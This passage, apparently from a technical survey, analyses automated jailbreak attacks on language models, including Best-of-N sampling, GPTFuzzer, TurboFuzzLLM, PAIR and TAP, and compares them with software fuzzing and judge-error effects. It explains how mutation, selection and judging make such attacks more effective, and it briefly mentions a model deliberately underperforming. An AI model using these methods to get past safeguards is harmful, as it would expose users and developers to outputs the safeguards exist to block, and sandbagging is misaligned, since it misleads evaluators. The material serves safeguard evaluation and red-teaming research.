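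A low success rate also reflects the generator as much as the target. A different one-shot attack in the same study, also without feedback, succeeded on 0.42% of attempts against Fable 5 and on 7.63% against its successor, Fable 5.1. The rate against Fable 5.1 was within one percentage point of the rate for a full search.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 reports attack success by number of attempts. On a Gray Swan benchmark built from 1,804 prompt injections, attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt against Fable 5.1, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. The formula predicts this nearly proportional growth while np is small, so it is hard to tell from these figures at what point growth would slow.

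The system card also reports a longer test, in which Gray Swan trained an attacker against earlier Claude models and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. This attacker is neither cheap nor weak, but repeated attempts raise its chance of success in the same way. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 2.68% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally hard and the attempts independent, that rate would have given the attacker about an 84% chance of breaking all 40, and almost no chance of leaving 13 unbroken.

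### When more attempts add little or mislead

All of this assumes that attempts fail independently. If an input classifier blocks a subject however the attacker words it, 10,000 attempts fail for the same reason as the first. Some requests also seem to be hard to get past many models. When Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts each one took, the rankings for different models typically correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. An attacker who switches models may therefore get stuck on much the same requests.

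Switching off randomness in the target model gives only partial protection. Developers control this randomness with a setting called temperature, and at zero the model picks the most likely next word every time. Best-of-N attackers gained very little by repeating the original prompt 500 times at temperature zero, but random changes to the prompt still introduce variety. With those changes, lowering the temperature from one to zero reduced the success rates of text attacks by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

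Even at temperature zero, a commercial service can answer the same prompt differently because of small rounding differences between computers. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures under repeated sampling at this setting.

The judge's mistakes also accumulate with repetition. If a judge wrongly marks 0.1% of refusals as successes, it will record a false success on 63% of requests within 1,000 attempts at each, even if the target never complies. Hughes and colleagues had people check the flagged replies partly for this reason.

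False successes can also make a rate too low, because a search that stops at the first reply flagged as a success never makes the later attempts that might have worked. Hughes and colleagues saw this after their manual review, when the curves for two models flattened and wrongly suggested a limit to the attack.

### Reading a reported rate

Converting an attack's success rate on one attempt into its success rate within n attempts, or the reverse, requires knowing how the chance of success per attempt varies between requests. The two rates can rank attacks differently. When Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher success rate within 15 attempts. In tests by Angell and colleagues, the success rate against both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B was 1.6% with one answer, but 74.0% and 63.9% respectively with 10,000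 answers.

The choice of measure also affects how effective a safeguard looks. In the 200-attempt test, Anthropic added probes that inspect incoming material for hidden instructions. For Opus 5 with extended thinking, the share of successful attempts fell from 2.68% to 0.39%, a factor of about seven, while the number of scenarios with at least one success fell from 27 to 11, a factor of about two and a half. The per-attempt figure applies to an attacker who gets one try, and the per-scenario figure to one who can keep trying without running into rate limits or a ban.

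A result of zero successes needs the same care. If p is 0.1%, a test of 100 attempts will produce no successes about 90% of the time, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts will succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

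## What software fuzzing shows about blind mutation and feedback

Software testers have relied on large numbers of low-effort attempts since the late 1980s. They use fuzzers, which feed a program random or randomly changed inputs until it fails. Fuzzing is useful evidence here because researchers have run the same fuzzers with and without feedback, alone and together, and because a crash is much easier to recognise than a harmful answer.

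### Random input alone

Fuzzing began after rain on a dial-up line produced stray characters that crashed standard programs. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) recall that this happened while one of them was working from home. In response, they wrote a random character generator called fuzz and tried it on 88 utilities, including text editors and a mail program, across several versions of UNIX. On the six versions they tested at length, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung.

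The generator used no information about the programs, and the judge was a script that looked for the file UNIX saves after a crash. The method worked because so many programs handled unexpected input poorly. *Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) repeated the study and found that every system that could be compared had become noticeably more reliable, though failure rates were still significant.

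### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

Random characters rarely get far into a program that requires a particular input format, because they fail the first check. Coverage-guided fuzzers get further by recording which parts of the code each input reaches. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef et al., 2018) summarizes the procedure as a short loop.

The tester supplies a few starting inputs, or seeds, such as small valid image files. The fuzzer picks one, changes it at random and runs the program on the result, while counters inserted into the program record which branches of the code the input reaches. If the input crashes the program, the fuzzer saves it for the tester. If the input doesn't crash the program but reaches a branch that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer adds it to the queue to change again later. The fuzzer discards nearly all other inputs and repeats the process.

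Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with four particular bytes, and checks them one after another. A byte has 256 possible values, so a random file passes all four checks about once in 4.3 billion tries. Now suppose a coverage-guided fuzzer changes one of the four bytes at random on each try. It has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting the next byte right. When it does, the program reaches the code for the next check, so the fuzzer keeps the file. Four such steps take about 4,096 tries on average. At 1,000 tries a second, that is about four seconds, compared with 50 days for random files.

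The mutations are equally blind in both cases. The useful information comes from the program, whose separate checks work like the clicks in Simon's safe, and the queue preserves it. *Fuzzing: Challenges and Reflections* (Böhme, Cadar and Roychoudhury, 2020) likewise describes how coverage feedback lets a fuzzer gradually reach deeper code. It also describes sanitizers, which add checks to a program to expose errors that might otherwise go unnoticed. Adding a sanitizer is like using a better judge in an attack on a language model.

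Klees and colleagues tested how much feedback contributes by switching off coverage tracking in AFL, a widely used fuzzer. They ran both versions on the video software FFmpeg for 24 hours at a time, starting from an empty file. The normal version found a median of 382.5 crashing inputs, and the version without coverage tracking found none.

Starting from a valid video file reversed the result. The blind version found 5,000 crashing inputs and the normal one found 102. Many of those inputs may have triggered the same few bugs, so the counts don't show how many separate bugs each version found. Still, a valid file already contains the structure that an unaided search would have to discover, and a blind mutator can cause many crashes by altering it. An attacker who starts from a prompt someone else developed has a similar advantage.

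### Fuzzers that share their seeds

Different fuzzers get stuck in different places. *EnFuzz* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2018) illustrates this with a program that crashes only if one piece of text matches a first secret string and another matches a second. One fuzzer can find the first string and another can find the second. Neither reaches the bug when run alone. If the first fuzzer shares the input that passed the first check, the second can start from that input, find the second string and trigger the crash.

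Chen and colleagues' system, EnFuzz, runs several fuzzers side by side and regularly gives all of them any input that has reached new code. The team compared it with its member fuzzers on 24 real programs from a Google test suite, averaging over ten runs. EnFuzz and each member had four processor cores for 24 hours, so the test is close to the equal-budget comparison that the definition of a stronger combination requires.

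| Fuzzers on the four cores | Seeds shared? | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| AFL (two copies), AFLFast, FairFuzz | No | 12 |
| AFL only | Yes | 34 |
| AFL (two copies), AFLFast, FairFuzz | Yes | 37 |
| libFuzzer only | Yes | 37 |
| AFL, AFLFast, FairFuzz, QSYM | Yes | 41 |
| AFL, AFLFast, FairFuzz, libFuzzer | Yes | 53 |
| AFL, AFLFast, libFuzzer, Radamsa | Yes | 60 |

AFLFast and FairFuzz are variants of AFL that choose or change seeds differently. A mixture of the three that didn't share seeds did far worse than copies of AFL that did. Once the mixture shared seeds too, it did only slightly better than AFL. Most of the remaining gain came from adding other kinds of fuzzers: libFuzzer, which measures coverage differently, and Radamsa, which writes variations on sample files without using any information about the program.

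The full combination found 60 bugs, compared with 37 for its best member. A tester who knew in advance which of the four members suited each program, and gave that one all the cores, would have found about 53, going by the counts for each program. On one program, however, libFuzzer alone found two bugs and the combination found one.

Combining fuzzers adds much less when one member is already close to the limit. Chen and colleagues also tested fuzzers on four small programs with artificial bugs. AFL found 14 bugs, QSYM, which can calculate the inputs needed to pass difficult checks, found 1,170, and an ensemble that included QSYM found 1,178. On the larger Google programs, adding QSYM raised the AFL family's total only from 37 to 41. A component's value therefore depends heavily on the target.

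### Fuzzing joined to symbolic execution

QSYM handles difficult checks with a form of symbolic execution, which treats the input as unknowns, collects the conditions along a path through the program, and solves them. This technique can pass checks that defeat a random search. The slides for *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) contrast a check for any number between 10 and 100, which random guesses soon pass, with a check that the number's square is 152,399,025. Only 12,345 passes the second check, and a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was, but a solver finds the answer at once.

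Symbolic execution struggles with programs that have many paths, and a program with just 30 independent two-way branches has more than a billion. Driller therefore leaves most of the exploring to AFL. When AFL stops finding new code, Driller passes AFL's saved inputs to the symbolic engine, which retraces them and solves for new inputs that take the branches they missed. AFL then continues from those new inputs.

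Stephens and colleagues tested Driller on 126 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, for automated security systems. Symbolic execution alone crashed 16 programs and fuzzing alone crashed 68, or 71 different programs between them. Driller, which combines the two methods, crashed 77.

The symbolic engine contributed little directly. It was called on for 41 programs and produced useful inputs for only 13. In those 13, its own inputs accounted for about 15% of the code transitions discovered, and fuzzing from those inputs accounted for another 57%. The fuzzer needed the engine, which takes more computation, only to get past a few obstacles.

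The comparison gave Driller somewhat more computing power than AFL. AFL had four cores per program in both tests, but Driller could also use a shared pool of 64 cores for symbolic execution. Spread evenly over the 41 programs that needed help, the pool adds about one and a half cores per program. The extra cores probably do not explain the gain, because some checks required one exact value out of about four billion, but a stricter test would have given them to AFL too.

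The choice of programs is a larger concern. When Eißfeldt (2016) pointed other AFL users to the paper in *'Driller' tool uses AFL*, AFL's creator, Michal Zalewski, called the approach viable but said that finding new bugs in well-fuzzed, real-world code would validate it more strongly. EnFuzz has some evidence of this kind. In a separate test on 15 open-source and commercial programs, it found 60 previously unknown bugs in 24 hours, while the best single fuzzer found 35.

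### What more machines can buy

Adding computing power is simpler than adding components, but its returns diminish sharply. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, analysed runs of AFL and libFuzzer on nearly 300 programs. The time to find the same bugs again falls in proportion to the number of machines. With 512 machines, libFuzzer could repeat in under a minute what took one machine almost six hours. But each time the number of machines doubles, the number of additional bugs found in a fixed time grows by only a constant amount.

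Suppose the easiest bug in a program appears on one input in 1,000, and each next bug is half as likely to appear as the one before. As in the calculation for repeated jailbreak attempts, a fuzzer that has tried n inputs has probably found the bugs whose chance of appearing on any one input is well above 1/n. Doubling n therefore adds about one bug, and finding ten more takes about 1,000 times as many inputs. This is the limiting case b = 0 in the notation of the last section, where there are so many very rare bugs that more attempts never find a large share of them.

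The result depends on that spread of probabilities. If only one bug remains, or if all the bugs are equally hard to find, doubling the machines nearly doubles the chance of finding each one until success becomes likely. For most of these tests, Böhme and Falk simulated larger clusters by compressing the timeline of ordinary runs, which assumes that every machine can instantly use every other machine's discoveries. Real clusters would do worse. In a small check of this assumption, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that did not share their queues reached little more code than 32 blind ones.

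The exponential growth in effort applies to running the same fuzzer for longer, but a better fuzzer changes the probability that each input finds a bug. Cornelius Aschermann, one of the practitioners who responded to the findings, argued that better mutations and feedback can reduce the effort by orders of magnitude. Driller is an extreme example because it can find, with one call to a solver, a value that AFL would need billions of guesses to hit. A safeguard evaluation that models a stronger attacker only by increasing the number of attempts would miss this kind of improvement.

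### How to compare two fuzzers

Fuzzing results vary so much by chance that a small test can easily make the worse fuzzer look better. Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every evaluation. To see whether the problems mattered, they compared the fuzzers AFL and AFLFast using more than 50,000 hours of processor time. The table gives their counts of crashing inputs for one program, the utility nm.

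| Test | AFL | AFLFast |
|---|---|---|
| Empty seed, one run each | about 1,200 | about 800 |
| Empty seed, median of 30 runs | 448 | 1,239 |
| One valid seed, median | 23 | 24 |
| Three sampled seeds, after 6 hours | 0 | 4 |
| Three sampled seeds, after 24 hours | 14 | 8 |

Either fuzzer wins or they tie, depending on the row. Klees and colleagues therefore recommend repeating each experiment many times (they used 30 runs) and applying a statistical test to the difference. Even with 30 runs, the difference between medians of 51 and 39 crashes on another program could have been due to chance. More than half of the papers they reviewed, including Driller's, did not report the number of runs, so Driller's lead of six programs may be partly due to luck.

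They also recommend trying several kinds of seed, including an empty file, and running for at least 24 hours. An evaluation should compare a new fuzzer with a relevant baseline on a varied set of programs. In their tests, AFLFast did better than AFL on the utilities but showed no significant advantage on the image and video programs. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024) still presented the 2018 recommendations as the standard for a fair evaluation.

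Bug counts can also be unreliable, because fuzzers produce many inputs that trigger the same bug and the usual software for removing duplicates works badly. Klees and colleagues took 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's method classed as unique, checked them against the program's later repairs, and found that nine repairs fixed them all. EnFuzz's counts can suffer from a milder version of this problem, because they rely mainly on where in the code each crash happened. The exact total of 60 is therefore uncertain, but miscounting is unlikely to explain the jump from 12 to 37 when the same fuzzers began to share seeds.

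Most of this applies directly to evaluating AI safeguards. A thousand successful jailbreak prompts may exploit one weakness or many. The result of comparing two attacks may depend on the starting prompts or on when the tester stopped.

### Language models and fuzzers together

The largest recent test of combined systems was DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, whose final took place in August 2025. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied the code and records of all seven finalists. Each team had a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language model use. Its system had to run for about 143 hours without human help, finding and repairing vulnerabilities in real open-source software. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, notes that this was harder than working on the simplified programs of the earlier Cyber Grand Challenge.

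All seven finalists ran conventional fuzzers in parallel. Six also used language models to produce seeds, usually by having the model read the code, work out what input the code accepted and write a short script to generate examples. When a fuzzer got stuck at a particular check, some teams asked a model for an input that would get past it. Driller used symbolic execution for the same purpose. Five teams had language models try to write crashing inputs directly and gave the results to the fuzzers. Even failed attempts were useful, because an input that comes close to triggering a bug makes a good seed.

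The winner, Team Atlanta, designed its system as an ensemble of independent bug-finding modules that exchanged seeds. Trail of Bits came second with mid-tier language models, reasoning that stronger ones are unnecessary if people divide the problem well in advance. The fourth-placed system ran 23 separate language model strategies with a simple design. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that it found 28 vulnerabilities, six of them previously unknown.

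These results show that language models and fuzzers work well together in practice, but they don't show how much the combination added. No team entered its components separately on the same budget, and a successful repair earned up to three times as many points as a crashing input. Complexity was also a risk. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes a set of repair agents attached to a continuously running fuzzer, notes that any failing component could bring down the whole system because teams could not touch their systems once the contest began. *Code-Augur* (2026), a paper on vulnerability-finding agents, cites a later project, OSS-CRS, that adapts the contest systems to real-world open-source software.

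### What changes when the target is a language model

A language model runs almost the same code for every prompt, so code coverage would not distinguish a promising prompt from a useless one. Fuzzers built for language models, which the next section describes, usually measure progress by a judge's score instead. This is a weaker signal than coverage, which shows unambiguously whether an input reached a new branch. A score of 0.3 may reflect real progress or just a quirk of the judge.

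A successful prompt also doesn't cause a crash, so testers have to rely on a judge that makes mistakes to identify success. They can't easily sort successful prompts into separate weaknesses by seeing which fix stops each one, because retraining a model may affect many prompts at once.

Random variation in a target's replies makes it harder to build on earlier progress. An input that crashes a program will usually crash it again, so a fuzzer can safely keep it. But suppose 100 equally good prompts each have a 5% chance of drawing a partial answer. A search that tries each one once will keep about five, even though they are no better than the ones it discards. Sending each of the five ten more times would reveal this, but would take 50 more calls to the target.

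Attackers can also make far fewer calls to a model than a fuzzer can make to a program. For their largest set of tests, Böhme and Falk chose programs that could process more than 1,000 inputs a second, which allows over 20 million in a six-hour run. The largest budget in the Best-of-N experiments was 10,000 attempts per request. A fuzzer can work even if nearly all its mutations are wasted, but someone attacking a commercial model pays for every call and risks losing the account. That gives attackers a strong reason to replace blind mutation with a language model that can write more promising prompts.

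## Mutation, selection and judging in attacks on language models

Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) adapted fuzzing to language models in *GPTFUZZER*, a system modelled on AFL in which one model does the mutating and another does the judging. The models they attacked are now several generations old, so the success rates are a poor guide to current safeguards. The study is still useful because they changed one part of the system at a time and measured the effect.

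### How GPTFuzzer works

GPTFuzzer searches for templates, which are passages of text with a gap where any harmful request can go. Its pool starts with 77 templates that people had written and shared online. In each round, a selection rule picks a template from the pool and ChatGPT writes a changed version. The software puts a request in the gap and sends the result to the target, and a judge decides whether the reply complies. GPTFuzzer adds the new template to the pool if it works and discards it otherwise.

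The mutations need a language model because the changes AFL makes to a file would turn most prose into nonsense. ChatGPT can write a new template in the style of an existing one, merge two templates, add text to the beginning of a template, shorten it or rephrase it. Its output is partly random, so the same kind of change to the same template gives a different result each time.

The judge is a small language model that Yu and colleagues trained on ChatGPT replies they had labelled by hand. On replies to requests it had not seen in training, it wrongly accepted 2.7% of the failed attacks and missed 5.9% of the successful ones. GPT-4, a much larger model, wrongly accepted 8.2% of the failed attacks and took 87 minutes to grade a set of replies that the small judge graded in 37 seconds.

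The main target was Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had resisted most of the original templates. GPTFuzzer could query the target 50,000 times and tried every new template on all 100 requests, so it could test only 500 new templates. Each template's score was the share of requests on which it worked, which gave the search a graded measure of progress even though the judge's verdicts were only yes or no. A template that worked on three requests scored higher than one that worked on a single request, and the search could build on both.

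The selection rule has to divide the budget between templates that have done well and templates it has hardly tried. Yu and colleagues tested random choice, a round-robin rule that takes each template in turn, and a rule called UCB (upper confidence bound), which picks the template with the highest value of

r̄ + c·√(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the template's average score, n is how often the search has picked it, N is the number of rounds so far, and c is a constant. Suppose that after 100 rounds the search has picked template A nine times, with an average score of 0.30, and template B once, with a score of 0.10. If c is 0.1, the formula gives A 0.40 and B 0.31, so the search picks A next. If c is 0.2, it gives A 0.49 and B 0.53, so the search picks B.

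UCB tended to keep picking from one family of templates. Yu and colleagues therefore designed their own rule, which arranges the templates in a family tree and follows the most promising branch. The rule sometimes stops partway down to reuse an older template, and it gives less credit for successes that come after many generations of changes.

### What each part of GPTFuzzer contributed

The table shows the share of the 100 requests on which the best template worked, and the share on which at least one of the best five worked. Every version of GPTFuzzer had the same number of calls.

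| Version | Best template | Best five |
|---|---|---|
| Original human-written templates | 20% | 47% |
| Full GPTFuzzer | 60% | 87% |
| Random selection | 37% | 55% |
| Round-robin selection | 29% | 59% |
| UCB selection | 55% | 81% |
| Only writing new templates in the same style | 37% | 55% |
| Only merging | 47% | 72% |
| Only adding text at the beginning | 39% | 65% |
| Only shortening | 23% | 49% |
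| Only rephrasing | 32% | 59% |

With round-robin selection, the best template was only nine points better than the best human-written one, although the mutating model, judge and budget were the same as in the full system. Most of the full system's improvement therefore depended on how it chose what to mutate. The full set of mutations also beat merging, the best single mutation, by 13 points for the best template and 15 for the best five. This meets the equal-budget definition of a combination that is stronger than its parts.

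The smaller differences may be chance, because the table gives a single figure for each version. In another experiment, GPTFuzzer's best template reached 47% when the system started only from templates that had already worked on at least one request, and 53% when it started only from templates that had never worked. Worse starting templates probably don't help, so that six-point difference is probably chance, and the five-point gap between UCB and the full system may be too. The 31-point gap for round-robin is much less likely to be chance. All the results are somewhat higher than they would be on new requests, because the researchers chose the best templates using the same requests they scored them on.

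Starting templates mattered more when GPTFuzzer attacked one request at a time. Yu and colleagues gave it up to 500 calls for each of the 46 requests that no human-written template had broken. Starting from all 77 templates, it broke 43 of them with an average of 178 calls. Starting from the five most effective templates, it broke all 46 with an average of 22. But identifying those five had taken 7,700 calls, or about 167 per request. That cancels out the saving unless an attacker reuses the five templates on many more requests.

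### Dropping bad candidates early

In *TURBOFUZZLLM*, Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that GPTFuzzer wasted many of its calls. Its templates often succeeded on the same easy requests, and it tried each template on every request even when the template was plainly failing. Their version, built at Amazon Web Services, tries the original templates unchanged in a warm-up stage before it starts mutating them. It also adds five new mutations, abandons a template that fails on an initial sample of requests, and learns from earlier results which templates and mutations to pick.

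With 4,000 calls to GPT-4o for 200 requests, TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 98% of the requests and GPTFuzzer on 28%. Both systems used the same mutating model and judge, and both stopped attacking a request once they had succeeded on it. On GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma 7B, both systems reached 100%.

| Version tested on GPT-4o | Requests broken |
|---|---|
| Full TurboFuzzLLM | 98% |
| Without the warm-up | 93% |
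| Without the new selection rules | 76% |
| Without the new mutations | 54% |
| Without early abandonment | 31% |
| Without early abandonment or the warm-up | 42% |
| GPTFuzzer | 28% |
| GPTFuzzer with five times as many calls | 69% |

Early abandonment made the largest difference, although it neither writes prompts nor grades replies. Testing every template on all 200 requests would use up 4,000 calls after only 20 templates. Dropping failing templates early leaves calls for many more candidates. The full system also did better than GPTFuzzer with five times the budget.

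Removing both early abandonment and the warm-up weakened the attack less than removing early abandonment alone. The warm-up is useful alongside early abandonment but can be harmful without it, probably because it then uses much of the budget sending out the original templates before the search begins.

Removing the new mutations from TurboFuzzLLM lowers its success rate by 44 points, removing the new selection rules lowers it by 22, and removing the warm-up and early abandonment together lowers it by 56. These drops total 122 points, but the difference between TurboFuzzLLM and GPTFuzzer is 70. The parts rely on each other, so the total counts some points more than once. Removing a part shows what it adds to that system, and the same part might add little to another.

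The most valuable new mutation reuses earlier progress. The mutating model compares an original template with a successful descendant, identifies what changed, and makes the same change to a different template. The success rate fell to 61% without this mutation, and to 69% without another that uses a fixed passage based on earlier research. Part of TurboFuzzLLM's advantage therefore comes from previously published knowledge, which the count of 4,000 calls doesn't reflect.

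Weaker evidence comes from tests on a newer target, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a search against it in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The full system found 47 failures, compared with 35 without evolutionary mutation, 31 without prompts written by a language model and 28 without a curated set of seeds. The failures included jailbreaks and other problems, such as deliberate underperformance. If the failures occurred independently, chance could explain the difference between 47 and 35, but it is less likely to explain the drop to 28.

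Wei and colleagues also removed a rule that kept the prompts different from one another. The number of failures fell only from 47 to 39, but the number of previously undocumented kinds fell from 12 to six, and two of the six categories of failure disappeared. Most of that loss would not show up in a success rate alone. A search that keeps only its highest scorers can find many versions of the same weakness, much as a fuzzer can produce thousands of crashes from nine bugs.

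### PAIR and TAP

Other attacks from 2023 use no seed pool. The attacker model writes a prompt for one particular request, then revises it based on the target's reply. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes one such attack, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). The attacker model receives the whole history of prompts, replies and scores, and writes a plan for improving the prompt before each revision. The target receives only the current prompt.

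PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 requests against Vicuna, an open model from 2023, with an average of ten calls per success. It succeeded on none against Claude 2.1. Most successes came from the first or second prompt in a conversation, and later prompts added less and less. The attacker model got stuck repeating itself in very long conversations, so Chao and colleagues ran many short ones in parallel. Much of PAIR's strength may come from these fresh starts rather than from refining prompts within a conversation.

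The judge in PAIR also gives the attacker model little guidance. It outputs only yes or no, and a yes ends the search, so every score the attacker model receives is a no. Any other information about a failed prompt has to come from the wording of the target's reply.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR from a single line of refinement to a tree. In this attack, called TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), the attacker model writes several variations of each surviving prompt. The judge first removes any variation that no longer asks for the original information, which saves calls to the target. It then scores the target's replies from 1 to 10, and a 10 ends the search. Otherwise TAP keeps the highest-scoring prompts, each with its own history, and branches again from them. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as a beam search,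 a standard method that keeps a limited number of the best candidates at each step.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested what branching and pruning contribute, using 50 requests and GPT-4-Turbo as the target. The full attack broke 84% of the requests with an average of 22.5 calls each. Without branching, it broke 48% with 33.1 calls. They repeated the version without branching 40 times and counted a request as broken if any repetition succeeded, so fewer calls can't explain its lower success rate. The difference of 18 requests is too large to attribute to chance.

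Without the check for off-topic prompts, TAP's success rate fell to 72%. That is six fewer successes, which could be chance, but the average number of calls more than doubled, to 55.4. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that off-topic prompts can also crowd out useful ones, because TAP keeps only a fixed number of prompts after each round. If enough variations have drifted, TAP may delete every prompt that is still on topic.

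TAP's detailed scores mattered very little. When the judge scored replies only as success or failure, TAP broke 86% of the requests with an average of 23.4 calls. That was one more request than it broke with the ten-point scale. With only two possible scores, all the failed prompts tie and TAP picks among them arbitrarily. Its advantage over the version without branching therefore probably comes from trying several continuations of each conversation and discarding those that have gone off topic, rather than from working towards higher scores step by step. In Simon's safe, by contrast, the whole saving came from the clicks.

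### Does a better judge make a stronger attack?

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested the judge's effect directly in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, a study mainly about how attack success falls as targets become more capable than their attackers. They ran PAIR with two small attacker models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, and for each one changed only the model that judged replies during the search. A separate judge, which had no influence on the search, then determined which replies were harmful.

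The choice of judge hardly affected how often at least one of up to 25 attempts at a request worked. But the single prompt that the judge ranked highest worked more often as the judge became more capable. More capable judges picked better prompts from the batch, but they didn't lead the attacker models to write better ones.

Suppose an attacker writes 25 prompts for a request and three of them work. The request counts as broken within 25 attempts, however the judge ranks the prompts. A judge that ranks them at random puts a working prompt first 12% of the time, while a perfect judge always does. The judge can affect the result over all 25 attempts only by influencing which prompts the attacker writes. In this experiment the attacker received the judge's feedback, but that made no clear difference.

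Panfilov and colleagues conclude that attackers don't need expensive judges inside the loop, because they can sort the results afterwards. That seems right for PAIR with few attempts, and it fits TAP's results on two-level scoring. But someone still has to recognise the successes at the end, and an attacker who can use only one answer needs a judge that ranks well.

The result does not carry over to every search. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo as TAP's judge, success against GPT-4-Turbo fell from 84% to 4%. GPT-3.5 Turbo often accepted replies in which the target had not complied, and because TAP stops at the first success, its searches ended after an average of 4.4 calls. With Llama Guard, a small model trained to recognise unsafe text, as the judge, TAP succeeded on 26% of requests, even without the off-topic check. False successes do much less damage when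 an attack makes all its attempts and has another judge grade them later.

Judges also matter more in searches that build on the candidates they accept. In PAIR, each conversation continues from its latest prompt whatever the score. In GPTFuzzer, the judge determines which templates enter the pool, and later templates are built from those. A template enters if it appears to work on even one of the 100 requests. If the judge makes independent errors at its measured false positive rate of 2.7%, a template that fails on all 100 requests still has a 1 − 0.973¹⁰⁰, or about 94%, chance of entering the pool.

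The real figure was probably lower, because plain refusals are easy to recognise and the 2.7% also includes harder cases. The selection rule gives some protection too. A useless template would average about 0.03, while a good one might average 0.60, so a rule that favours high averages would soon choose the useless one only rarely. Round-robin selection would keep choosing both equally often. This could partly explain why it did so badly, although Yu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

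A judge also matters more when an attack needs several rare steps to succeed, as in the earlier four-change example. PAIR usually succeeded early or not at all, so there was little partial progress for a judge to preserve. An experiment in which the judge made little difference can't rule out that judges matter for multi-step attacks unless it includes requests that take several steps to break.

### How a search exploits its judge's errors

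Even the best current judges make enough mistakes to distort the result of a search. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two sets of replies. The most accurate judge mistook 5.8% of failed attacks for successes in one set and 3.9% (about 10 of 257) in the other.

These mistakes accumulate in a search just as they do in repeated attempts without feedback. If a judge wrongly accepts 3.9% of failures and its errors are independent, it will report at least one false success in 25 failed attempts about 63% of the time. Suppose an attack breaks 20% of requests within 25 attempts and fails every time on the other 80%. The judge will report false successes on about 63% of that 80%, raising the reported attack success rate to about 70%. With one attempt per request, the same judge would add only about three or four percentage points.

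A judge can look accurate and still be wrong about many of the successes it reports. In one of Mu's sets, people labelled only 73 of 330 replies as successful jailbreaks. One of the weaker judges agreed with these labels on 85.5% of replies, but more than a third of the replies it accepted as successful were failures. Failures were so common that a modest error rate among them produced many false successes. Most searches have an even higher share of failures, particularly against a well-defended target.

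Searching can also raise the judge's error rate. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 draws a harmful answer, and one in 100 draws a harmless answer that the judge labels harmful. About ten of every eleven prompts that the search keeps are then judge errors. If half the rewordings of a kept prompt inherit whatever made it score well, about 45% of the next batch will draw harmless answers that are mislabeled this way, compared with 1% of the first. Harmful answers also become more common, but they are still only one in eleven of the reported successes. A tester who had measured the judge's errors on the first batch would badly underestimate them in the second.

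*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared judges with human labels on replies to several attacks, distinguishes two ways that attacks can exploit a judge's errors. Best-of-N Jailbreaking can do so by giving the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake. Attacks that optimise for the judge's score can end up producing text that the judge overrates. Either can happen without the attacker intending it. The study found that many attacks, and Best-of-N in particular, owed part of their measured success to judge errors. The problem mainly affects tests that, unlike the original Best-of-N study, don't have people check the replies the judge flagged.

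The study's main finding, that judges often do little better than chance, probably understates their accuracy in ordinary use. Its human labellers saw only replies that one automatic judge had already accepted as harmful. This removed nearly all the plain refusals, which judges usually recognise, and left unusually difficult cases. The finding is good evidence of how judges perform on the replies an attack is likely to report as successes, but not of their accuracy on everything a target writes.

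The study corrects a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of accepted replies that are actually harmful. Suppose attack A has a reported rate of 80% and attack B has one of 50%. If the judge's precision is 40% on A's replies and 80% on B's, the corrected rates are 32% and 40%, so B is the better attack. The correction has to use a separate precision for each attack, because with a single average A would still rank first.

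The choice of judge can greatly affect a comparison between attacks. Mehrotra and colleagues used GPT-4 both to guide their attacks and to grade them, and by that measure TAP had a success rate of 84% against GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 44% for PAIR. When they labelled the replies themselves, without knowing which attack had produced each one, the rates were 76% and 58%, which cut TAP's lead from 40 points to 18. The human labels followed somewhat different guidelines, so mistakes by GPT-4 may not explain the whole change.

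Besides using a separate final judge and manual checks, a tester can collect several accepted replies for each request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that this makes the results more reliable. In the example with 25 failed attempts and a 3.9% error rate, requiring two accepted replies lowers the chance of a false success from 63% to about 25%. The stricter rule will miss requests on which the attack really succeeded only once. It also helps less when both replies come from closely related prompts, because the replies may fool the judge for the same reason.

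## Recombining known techniques

Merging two existing templates was the most effective single mutation in GPTFuzzer. Some attacks rely entirely on recombination, searching for combinations of published techniques that work better than the originals. People who write jailbreaks by hand also combine techniques. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) labelled the techniques in a set of jailbreak conversations and found more than one in most of them.

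### How combinations multiply

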